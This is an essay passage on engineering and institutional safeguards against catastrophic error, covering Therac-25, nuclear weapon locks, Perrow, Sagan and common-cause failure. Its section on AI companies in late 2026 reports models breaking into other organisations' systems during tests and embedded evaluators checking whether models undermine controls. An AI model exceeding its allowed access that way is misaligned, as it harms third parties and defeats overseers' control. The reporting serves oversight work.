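When people cannot count on a small accident to warn them, they need protection in place before the first error. The fourth premise of the argument from error is that such protection is possible, because safeguards that do not depend on the operator can make a disaster less likely or less severe. Engineers have long built such safeguards, and in at least one case the same error occurred on two machines, only one of which had the safeguard.

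### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can make an error less likely, limit how far its effects spread, or make recovery possible.

A patient who breathes pure nitrous oxide instead of oxygen will suffocate, and a hurried technician can confuse the cylinders. Manufacturers of anaesthetic machines therefore fit the oxygen mounting with pins that match only the holes in oxygen cylinders. The pins make it almost impossible for a technician who picks up the wrong cylinder to attach it.

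A reactor's containment building can limit the harm from operators' errors, although it does not prevent the errors themselves. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators did not recognise that a valve had stuck open, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the reactor's core melted, but the thick concrete building around it kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no full containment, and its fallout crossed Europe. That explosion was far more violent and might have burst an American containment too, but the building at Three Mile Island clearly reduced the harm from the operators' error.

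Recovery from a mistake usually depends on something the mistake could not affect. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores program code for its customers, meant to delete data from one server but deleted the live database on another. GitLab then discovered that none of its five backup methods worked. It lost about six hours of changes rather than everything because the same engineer happened to have made a copy earlier that day.

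In the formula for expected loss, N × p × L, the pins lower p, the chance of error, while containment and backup copies lower L, the loss from each error. Recovery can also keep a terrible mistake from becoming a fatal one. The seed vault on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen might help survivors of a war or a crop disease grow food again, though it makes neither less likely. If a mistake would leave no survivors, only prevention and containment can help.

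### Why instructions rank low

Safety engineers' best-known ranking of safeguards is the five-level *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). Elimination, which removes the hazard, ranks first. Next come substitution, which replaces the hazard with something less dangerous, and engineering controls, such as a guard that keeps people away from a blade. Administrative controls, which include training, warning signs and rules, rank fourth, and protective equipment that workers wear ranks last.

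At the invented vaccine plant, where live and killed virus share a cold room, the owners could eliminate the hazard by moving the live virus to another site, or substitute a weakened strain that causes no disease. A filling line that physically accepts only vials for killed virus would be an engineering control, and a rule that staff must read each label twice would be an administrative one. Gloves and masks would protect the staff but not the patients.

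According to NIOSH, elimination, substitution and engineering controls are more effective because they work "without significant human interaction". A rule works only if people remember and follow it every time, even when they are tired or in a hurry.

The more often a task is repeated, the more a built-in safeguard helps. Suppose a worker enters a robot's enclosure 20 times a day, 250 days a year, and is told to switch the robot off first. If he forgets once in 1,000 times, he enters with the robot still on about five times a year. If a switch on the gate cuts the power and fails once in 100,000 openings, that happens about once every 20 years. Training might halve his error rate, but matching the switch would require a hundredfold reduction.

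The ranking is a rule of thumb from workplaces, where people know the hazard and meet it every day. People cannot eliminate a hazard they have not identified. An older version of the *Hierarchy of Controls* also notes that elimination may be cheap and simple while a process is being designed, but may require major changes to equipment and procedures once the process is running. This is a second reason to build safeguards in early, even against hazards that could never be fatal to a society.

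All the higher levels still rely on human judgement, but they shift the burden from the operator to the designer, who has more time, can ask colleagues to check the work, and has to be right once rather than 5,000 times a year. However, a designer's mistake goes into every copy of the machine, as CrowdStrike's did.

### Whose mistake does it survive?

To find out how external a safeguard is, ask whose mistake it would survive.

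An interlock is a device that prevents a machine from running in an unsafe state, without relying on the operator. In a microwave oven, a switch turns the oven off when someone opens the door, which protects a cook who forgets to stop it. The switch will not protect the cook if the manufacturer wired it wrongly or a café owner taped it down to save time.

Auditors and regulators are outside the organisation, so they can catch the mistakes of its designers and managers. In September 1960 the American company Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide. By law, a drug could go on sale after sixty days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency as a reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, although the company pressed her repeatedly. She had still not approved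 it when doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. The United States had 17 known cases, compared with thousands in West Germany. Even those 17 cases revealed a gap in the safeguard, because Merrell had been free to give the drug to more than a thousand doctors for trials.

A national regulator can seldom correct its own government, so a safeguard against government mistakes has to be outside the state. The main example is a treaty with inspections. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons before anthrax escaped from its military laboratory at Sverdlovsk. The convention provided for no inspections, so no outsider was in a position to discover the laboratory's work or its missing filter. The 1993 convention on chemical weapons does have inspectors, who watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles and confirmed in 2023 that the last of these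 were gone. However, a government can hide a stockpile or a factory from inspectors. It can also leave a treaty, as North Korea did in 2003 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Safeguards further from the operator can work despite mistakes by more people, but they usually act more slowly and with less force. The oven's switch cuts the power in a fraction of a second. Kelsey needed more than a year, but she could keep the drug off the market. A treaty inspector who finds a violation can only report it, and governments then have to agree on a response. An inspector at Sverdlovsk could not have helped on the day someone started the machinery without a filter, but he might have helped a great deal a year earlier by insisting on a device that stopped the machinery whenever a filter was missing. Outside bodies often do most good by making sure that faster safeguards exist and that nobody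 has switched them off.

Independence from the operator, however complete, does not protect against a mistake that everyone shares. If the physicists in 1945 had been wrong to believe that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, an inspector who had learned physics from the same textbooks would have let the Trinity test go ahead.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from public documents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. No authority ever officially investigated them (Leveson, *Medical Devices*), so some of what happened inside the manufacturer remains unknown.

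The machine treated shallow tumours with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deep tumours, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

On the older Therac-20, separate electrical circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from firing in an unsafe state. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not duplicate these protections on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion but did not justify the figure.

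When the software detected certain problems, it paused the treatment and displayed a code. The operator could resume by pressing P, for "proceed". A therapist at one clinic said that about forty of these messages appeared on some days. Because the messages were almost always harmless, operators learned to press the key.

The first known victim was a woman in Marietta, Georgia, who lost a breast and the use of an arm. AECL did not believe its machine could have caused the injury. In July 1985, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused with a message that it had delivered no dose, and the operator pressed P. This happened several times, and the patient received a large overdose. AECL could not reproduce the fault but guessed that a small switch on the turntable was to blame. It changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

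A hospital in Yakima, Washington, had one of the modified machines. Leveson and Turner recount that a woman treated there that December developed reddened skin in parallel stripes. Nobody recognised it as an overdose until investigators understood the later accidents.

At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. The screen showed the correction, but the software could miss changes made during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. The software left the beam at X-ray strength with no target in the way. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain, and she pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt a jolt like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the second one hit him. He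 probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, against a normal dose of about 200.

AECL's engineers tested the machine and found nothing wrong, and the centre put it back into use. In April the same message appeared during another man's treatment. This time the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out that the overdose happened only when someone edited the screen quickly, which explains why AECL's slower tests had missed it. The last accident, again in Yakima, came from a different software fault. Whenever one of the program's counters returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass, the software skipped a check on the equipment's position.

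Both men in Tyler died of their overdoses, and the man in Yakima died of complications from his. The woman in Hamilton died of her cancer a few months after her overdose, which is probably why some accounts report four deaths and others three. The other two patients survived with injuries.

The best evidence that hardware interlocks would have saved these people comes from the older Therac-20. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that his machine's fuses kept blowing whenever a new class of students started using it. After he heard about the accidents in Tyler, he found that the students' unusual way of editing the screen triggered the same software fault. On the Therac-20 the fault merely blew fuses, because the machine's "hardware interlocks", as *The Therac-25 Incidents* puts it, "mitigated the consequences of the error".

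The P key was a poor substitute because it relied on the operator's judgement when the screen gave her wrong or meaningless information. It could not protect patients from her mistakes or the programmer's. After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told hospitals to remove the cap from the key that operators used to move back up the screen and to cover the contact with tape. The FDA found this inadequate and kept pressing the company. This pressure led AECL to include in its final repair plan of 1987 an independent hardware interlock that shuts off the beam, but only after three patients had received fatal overdoses.

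The case supports interlocks against programming errors in particular. But according to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as when engineers fail to consider a state the machine can enter. Engineers who overlook a danger will not build an interlock against it either. And in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. A programming error may therefore disable those backups too.

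### Nuclear weapons

A radiation machine that fails to fire does little harm, since the patient can come back tomorrow. Nuclear weapons are harder to make safe because their owners want them always to work when the proper authority orders their use and never to work otherwise. These goals conflict because every lock that makes an unwanted explosion less likely also adds a way for the weapon to fail after a proper order.

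Around 1960, American nuclear bombs sat under allied aircraft in Europe, in some places with only one American sentry to prevent their use. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons assigned to NATO. The lock keeps the weapon from arming without a code, which the troops beside the weapon do not have. It therefore protects against a mistake or a mutiny at the base, but not against a mistake by the people who send out the code.

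The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone handles or launches a nuclear weapon. In an American missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys at almost the same moment, using switches too far apart for one person to reach. The rule guards against one officer panicking, but not against a false order that both believe. Nor does it apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent, so these safeguards would not stop a president who mistook a false alarm for an attack.

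Military commanders often resisted the locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the US bomber and missile command had kept the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it worried more about delay than about misuse. The Air Force has denied that anyone ever used such a code. In Britain, the BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's until the late 1990s.

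A code or a second officer doesn't help against an accident that involves no order. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

Both bombs were set to "safe" when the aircraft broke up. A declassified report from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, describes what followed. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), the force of the crash started mechanical actions that normally required a person. The first bomb behaved much as if its crew had dropped it on a target. Its parachute opened, it went through most of the steps towards detonation, and it landed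 intact. The switch between "safe" and "arm", which a crew member would have had to set from the aircraft, prevented detonation.

The second bomb had the same type of switch that had protected the first. Its parachute did not open, and it broke apart in a muddy field. The switch was in the "armed" position by the time the bomb hit the ground, according to History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, which adds that this type of switch was highly vulnerable.

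Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) quotes Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, as writing in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and catastrophe. Jones thought that a short circuit in a disintegrating aircraft could plausibly have sent the arming signal, and he judged the bomb not safe enough for airborne alert. Others can fairly reply that the first bomb did not explode because a safety device worked, but a design in which a crash can defeat every protection except one leaves very little margin.

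A simple calculation suggests that the conflict between "always" and "never" is milder than it looks. Suppose a switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking when the crew wants to arm the bomb, and a 1 in 100 chance of closing by itself in a crash. If three such switches must all close to arm the bomb, the chance that it fails on command rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000, while the chance that a crash arms it falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. But this assumes that the switches fail independently, and a crash can easily damage several at once.

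Sandia's later designs tried to address that difficulty. A "strong link" stays open unless it receives a particular pattern of signals that a short circuit or fire is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the bomb needs to work, designed to fail early in a fire and disable the bomb before the strong link gives way. The American government also applied the top level of the engineers' ranking in 1968, when it stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert after another B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland. This removed the risk of bombs falling from aircraft on those flights. It also gave up some of the "always", since a surprise attack can more easily destroy bombers at their bases.

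### Outside checks on AI companies at the end of 2026

AI companies accepted several outside checks in the autumn of 2026, after models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Most of these checks are voluntary.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company rather than test a finished model from a distance. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same month. On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators will be able to watch training, follow decisions about models and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

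Accenture's independence is open to doubt. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks pooled or government money should fund such work in the long run. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the day of the announcement saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does have such business, since Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with the firm, under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. Evaluators whose colleagues sell the product have a reason to judge it leniently, even if nobody asks them to. Anthropic is also negotiating with METR, a non-profit evaluator that would use its own money. Critics object that METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff,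 while METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

OpenAI announced its arrangements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

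This is much less than an employee's access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which staff its evaluators may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article takes these terms from Apollo's own announcement. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes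 that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Neither promise binds the company that made it as a law would. OpenAI has signed agreements with its four assessors, but it can let them expire. The evaluators are independent of the engineers whose work they examine but only partly independent of the managers, who decide what the evaluators see. None of the announced terms gives them power to halt a training run or a release, though they can warn the company and, within limits, the public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but it also delays warning the public.

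Apollo's terms allow it to explain publicly what it could not examine. Without that right, readers could mistake a partial inspection for a complete one.

Embedded evaluators might have prevented the July incidents at Anthropic, where the company and an outside partner each misunderstood whether a test had internet access. An evaluator could have found the open connection in an afternoon, but only with permission to inspect the test network as well as the model. Evaluators also need enough time. When METR and another non-profit investigated OpenAI's break-in at the software company Hugging Face, three researchers had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

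Even an evaluator with full access would be working with an immature science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Nobody has a figure for an AI model comparable to the load that a lift inspector knows a cable must bear.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed it on 29 September. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agrees to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs. The controls are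 supposed to keep models from hacking or reaching systems in unintended ways, as models had done that summer.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. On 3 December officials and the companies added deadlines, which make a broken promise easier to notice but carry no penalty. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold the first meeting of the board committees by that January date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

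The accord's internal team is separate from the engineers who run a model, and the auditor comes from outside the company. Only the board committee has the authority to make managers act, so a good committee could stop a release that managers wrongly thought was safe. It would be less likely to stop a release that the whole board wanted, and it has no authority over a company that never signed the accord.

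Courts and existing law bind AI companies, but mostly after the harm is done. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Fear of such cases may make managers more careful. But a lawsuit cannot undo a fatal mistake, and the courts themselves might not survive one at planetary scale.

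From 2028, an Illinois law will require the AI developers it covers to undergo independent audits. Unlike the pledges and the accord, the law applies whether or not a company's managers agree to its terms. An auditor could discover that a company has neglected its own safety rules, and a regulator or a court could then act on the finding. But because audits are occasional, they could not stop a faulty test that does its damage in an afternoon, though they might lead the company to install a safeguard that would. The first compulsory audit is also more than a year away, and Congress could override the law before then.

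All of these checks operate inside one country. No treaty provides for inspections of AI, so if a government itself made the mistake, for instance by rushing an unsafe system into military use, foreign inspectors would have no right to examine the system.

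## How safeguards fail or add danger

Safeguards are themselves machines, rules and offices, so they can break down, and some have caused the kind of accident they were designed to prevent. Critics of the fourth premise accept that an interlock or an outside inspector often helps, but they argue that every addition makes the system harder to understand, so in the most dangerous systems the additions may do as much harm as good.

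### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed this complaint after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. More than a hundred alarms went off in the control room within minutes. A light misled the operators about the stuck valve because it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Many people blamed the operators, but Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

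Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), traced such accidents to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly see. For example, if a building's sprinklers and the cooling for its computer room share a water pipe, a plumber who shuts the pipe to repair a sprinkler may stop the computers, and their operators may look for the fault in the wrong place for hours. Tight coupling means there is little slack between parts, so trouble in one soon spreads to the next. If the computers overheat in three minutes instead of running for a day without cooling, nobody has time to find the plumber.

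A system must be both complex and tightly coupled to suffer what Perrow called a normal accident. A university is complex, but a muddle in one department rarely stops the others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for its engineers to understand. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expected small faults there to combine sooner or later in a way nobody had foreseen, and to spread before anyone understood them. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the system's design, not that they are common.

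In Perrow's view, a second pump or an extra sensor can add danger as well as reduce it. It can fail, it connects to other parts through new pipes and wires, and it may tempt managers to run the plant harder. Perrow also doubted that better organisation could solve the problem. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, but if it is also tightly coupled, it needs strict central control because there is no time for discussion. *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011), written after the reactor accidents in Japan, repeats his conclusion that some complex systems are "too dangerous to exist".

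### Fermi 1 and Chernobyl

Fermi 1 was an experimental reactor near Detroit, cooled by liquid sodium. Its designers worried that melted fuel could collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction, so they put a cone covered with zirconium plates there to spread the fuel out. On 5 October 1966 a piece of the zirconium broke loose, and the flowing sodium carried it against the inlets of the fuel assemblies. Two assemblies lost coolant and partly melted. Operators noticed odd readings, heard a radiation alarm and shut the reactor down by hand. The accident hurt nobody, but engineers needed more than a year to identify the piece of metal.

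At Fermi 1, a part added to limit a meltdown caused one, by a route its designers had not considered. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites the accident as support for Perrow on this point, but wrongly says it disabled the reactor permanently, when the reactor ran again from 1970 to 1972. The other safeguards worked. The alarm sounded, the shutdown stopped the reaction, and the building contained the radioactive material.

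The Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986 began with a safety test. If the plant lost outside electricity, its diesel generators would need up to a minute to start supplying the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning without steam could run the pumps until then. The grid controller postponed the test by several hours, so it fell to a less prepared night crew. The reactor's power then dropped almost to zero, and the crew pulled out most of the control rods to bring it partway back.

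In this state the reactor was unstable, because any extra boiling of its cooling water raised its power, which boiled more water. When an operator pressed the emergency button, the control rods began to descend. Each had a section that absorbs neutrons and stops the reaction, but below it hung a section of graphite, which absorbs very few. The graphite pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons at the bottom of the channels, so the emergency shutdown first raised power at the bottom of the core. The reactor exploded within seconds. Specialists disagree about how much of the final surge came from the rods and how much from the boiling water.

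Chernobyl shows that a safeguard can work in the wrong direction in a state its designers did not plan for. But it supports Perrow less than it first appears to, because engineers at a similar plant in Lithuania had seen the effect of the rods in 1983. The designers knew about it but had not corrected it, and the crew at Chernobyl apparently did not know how dangerous it was. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from older disasters, argues that this is typical of famous catastrophes, in which people often knew of the hazards and failed to act for social, political or economic reasons. Engineers later changed the rods in the surviving reactors of this type, some of which still run.

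Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was wrong to treat redundancy, the addition of duplicate parts, as the only engineering remedy. They rank it among the least effective and most expensive remedies. An engineer can also replace a dangerous material, remove an unnecessary connection, or fit something like the pins on oxygen cylinders. These changes make the system no more complex and sometimes make it simpler. Designers can also limit the harm from accidents they did not foresee, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

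### Organisations with few accidents

In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work but had few accidents, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. They called these high-reliability organisations. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book about this research, traces some of the early interest to groups for which "the first error was the last trial". Such groups had to find a way to learn other than from accidents.

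Their best-known example is the aircraft carrier, where jets take off and land in quick succession on a short, moving deck. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts were struck that the US Navy did this well with a young crew, even though half the officers left each year. Several people check the setting of the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and even the most junior sailor may call off a landing. The researchers found similar habits elsewhere: leaders put safety first and say so consistently, people near the problem have authority to act, crews train constantly, and everyone studies near misses. Perrow thought central control and local freedom were in conflict, but these researchers saw crews switch between the two as conditions required.

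*Safety in mind* reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Good organisation explains only part of the improvement, because the Navy also had far fewer aircraft by 2015 and had adopted angled decks and better landing lights.

Dulac and colleagues object that the Berkeley group chose systems that lack Perrow's two properties. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that they have time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone its flights in bad weather. If so, the success of these organisations fits Perrow's theory quite well. It is also easy to give the junior sailor authority to call off a landing, because doing so is nearly always safe. The emergency button at Chernobyl was also supposed to be a safe way to stop, but pressing it made things worse.

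### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, the political scientist who wrote *The Limits of Safety*, used the record of the American nuclear forces to compare the two theories. The case he chose was a hard one for Perrow's theory because the forces had never started an accidental war or set off a nuclear explosion by accident, and they had money, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan examined particular crises and accidents to see whether the features the Berkeley group admired were present and whether they had kept the weapons safe.

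He found close calls that the official record had obscured. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an Atlas missile there was ready for a test flight. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile on schedule. Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

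Sagan worried most about redundancy, and an incident involving the warning radar at Thule in Greenland shows why. On 24 November 1961 the American bomber command lost contact with both the radar station and the air defence headquarters. The lines were supposed to follow independent routes, so the officers could explain the loss only as an enemy attack or an incredible coincidence. They alerted their bases, and bomber crews started their engines. According to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of a B-52 bomber flying near Thule reached the radar station by radio and reported that there had been no attack.

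That flight worked as a backup. But in January 1968 another B-52 on the same patrol caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the Thule base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The Air Force had sent the aircraft to help rule out a false alarm, but it could have caused a very convincing one. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the station and one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost the station and its backup at the same instant, as it would in a Soviet attack.

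*Limits of safety* (1995), a conference summary of the research, names three conditions that limit nuclear safety. Complexity makes redundant devices prone to hidden shared failures, tight coupling lets one failure cause others, and people's loyalty to their own unit hinders learning from accidents. Sagan therefore judged that Perrow's theory explained the record better, though he did not call the nuclear forces incompetent. He wrote that they had done worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected, in a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

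Sagan went looking for close calls, so his cases cannot show how often the safeguards failed. This does not undermine his finding about Thule, which concerns how the backup could have failed. In *More Will Be Worse*, a later essay on the spread of nuclear weapons, he urged states to keep very small arsenals and to store the weapons in pieces, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. That would loosen the coupling, since someone who believed a false alarm would need hours to assemble a weapon.

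### The arithmetic of layers

The relay station in Colorado is an example of a common-cause failure, in which one shared weakness makes several safeguards fail together. When such failures are possible, multiplying the failure probabilities of the separate layers can make the protection look stronger than it is.

Suppose a plant has three safeguards, and each fails once in every 100 times that it has to act. As with the three switches on a bomb, all of them fail together only once in a million times if the failures are independent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. That shared cause alone strikes 0.05 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 2,000. With p for the chance that one safeguard fails, β for the share of failures with a common cause, and n for the number of safeguards, the chance that all of them fail is

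βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5 per cent of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 2,000 |

The second safeguard makes the plant about 17 times as safe. The third adds little, and the fourth lowers the chance of failure by less than one in a million. If the fourth also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disabling the others, as the zirconium at Fermi 1 disabled the cooling, the plant is safer without it. Halving the shared causes from 5 to 2.5 per cent would help far more, lowering the chance of total failure to about 1 in 4,000.

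A figure of 5 per cent is within the range of 1 to 10 per cent that engineers commonly assume for well-designed equipment. Maintenance can easily create a shared cause of failure where the design had none. Dulac and colleagues recount that in the 1980s an airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same small seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed.

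At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami left only a single emergency diesel generator able to power the plant's six reactors. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima* (2011) faults the standard method of risk assessment for handling such events badly. The surviving generator was cooled by air instead of sea water and stood on slightly higher ground than most of the others, which points to the remedy. It kept two reactors safe, while three of the other four melted down.

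Safeguards should differ in design, location, power supply and the people who maintain them. This answers much of the objection that a shared cause can make them fail together, but not all of it, because that cause can also be a false belief, as it would have been at Trinity if the physicists' textbooks had been wrong.

### When people feel protected

Even a safeguard that never fails may achieve less than its designers hoped, because people who feel protected sometimes take more risk. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety equipment required in American cars had not reduced road deaths, because drivers responded by driving more dangerously, which harmed pedestrians. In a 1980s experiment in Munich, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues without them and crashed about as often.

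Later studies of seat belts mostly contradicted Peltzman. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they brought in seat belt laws, and reported in 2003 that belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign of riskier driving. It is also hard to believe that riskier driving could cancel the whole benefit. A belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a serious crash by about 45 per cent, so drivers would need to have about 80 per cent more such crashes to cancel it.

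How much extra risk people take in response to a safeguard probably depends on whether they notice the protection and gain from taking the risk. A taxi driver notices better brakes at every corner and can use them to drive faster, but hardly anyone runs a reactor harder because the walls around it are thick.

But organisations can also make the exchange deliberately, as they did before the last flight of the shuttle Challenger. Each joint in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first, and Dulac and colleagues report that managers relied on this backup when they approved a launch in cold weather. The first seal's failure led to the second's, so the backup did not provide the margin of safety the managers had counted on.

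Sagan later warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure, partly because each guard may leave the work to the others. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three mechanisms Sagan proposed, including shared failures. A simulation can show that the mechanisms are coherent, but not how often they occur at real sites.

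### Operators with nothing to do

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can leave operators unprepared to take over from it. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and their skills fade without practice. As automation improves, operators get less practice, and the situations in which they must take over become more unusual.

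Air France Flight 447 was over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked the tubes that measured its speed. The autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand, which they had hardly ever done at that height. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew did not recognise what was happening. All 228 people aboard died. Nothing was wrong with the engines or the wings, and the crew would probably have flown on safely if they had held the aircraft level for about a minute.

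Bainbridge did not want designers to give up automation. Aviation's record supports keeping it, since flying became much safer over the decades when computers took over more of the work. She recommended spending more on training as the need for intervention became rarer. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and simulators let crews practise emergencies they may never face. A safeguard that acts entirely by itself, like the Therac-20's interlocks, largely avoids the problem. The objection is strongest against plans that depend on a person to step in at the last moment.

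### Erosion under pressure

A safeguard may also work well for years and then disappear. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied how shuttle managers came to accept damaged seals before the Challenger accident, called one form of this the normalisation of deviance. Each departure from the rules that does no harm becomes the standard for judging the next.

Commercial pressure makes safeguards fail faster. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing suppressed many of the safety activities for a new control system on its 737 MAX and told regulators that the system's success on a military tanker was enough evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and pilots did not learn of the differences before two fatal crashes.

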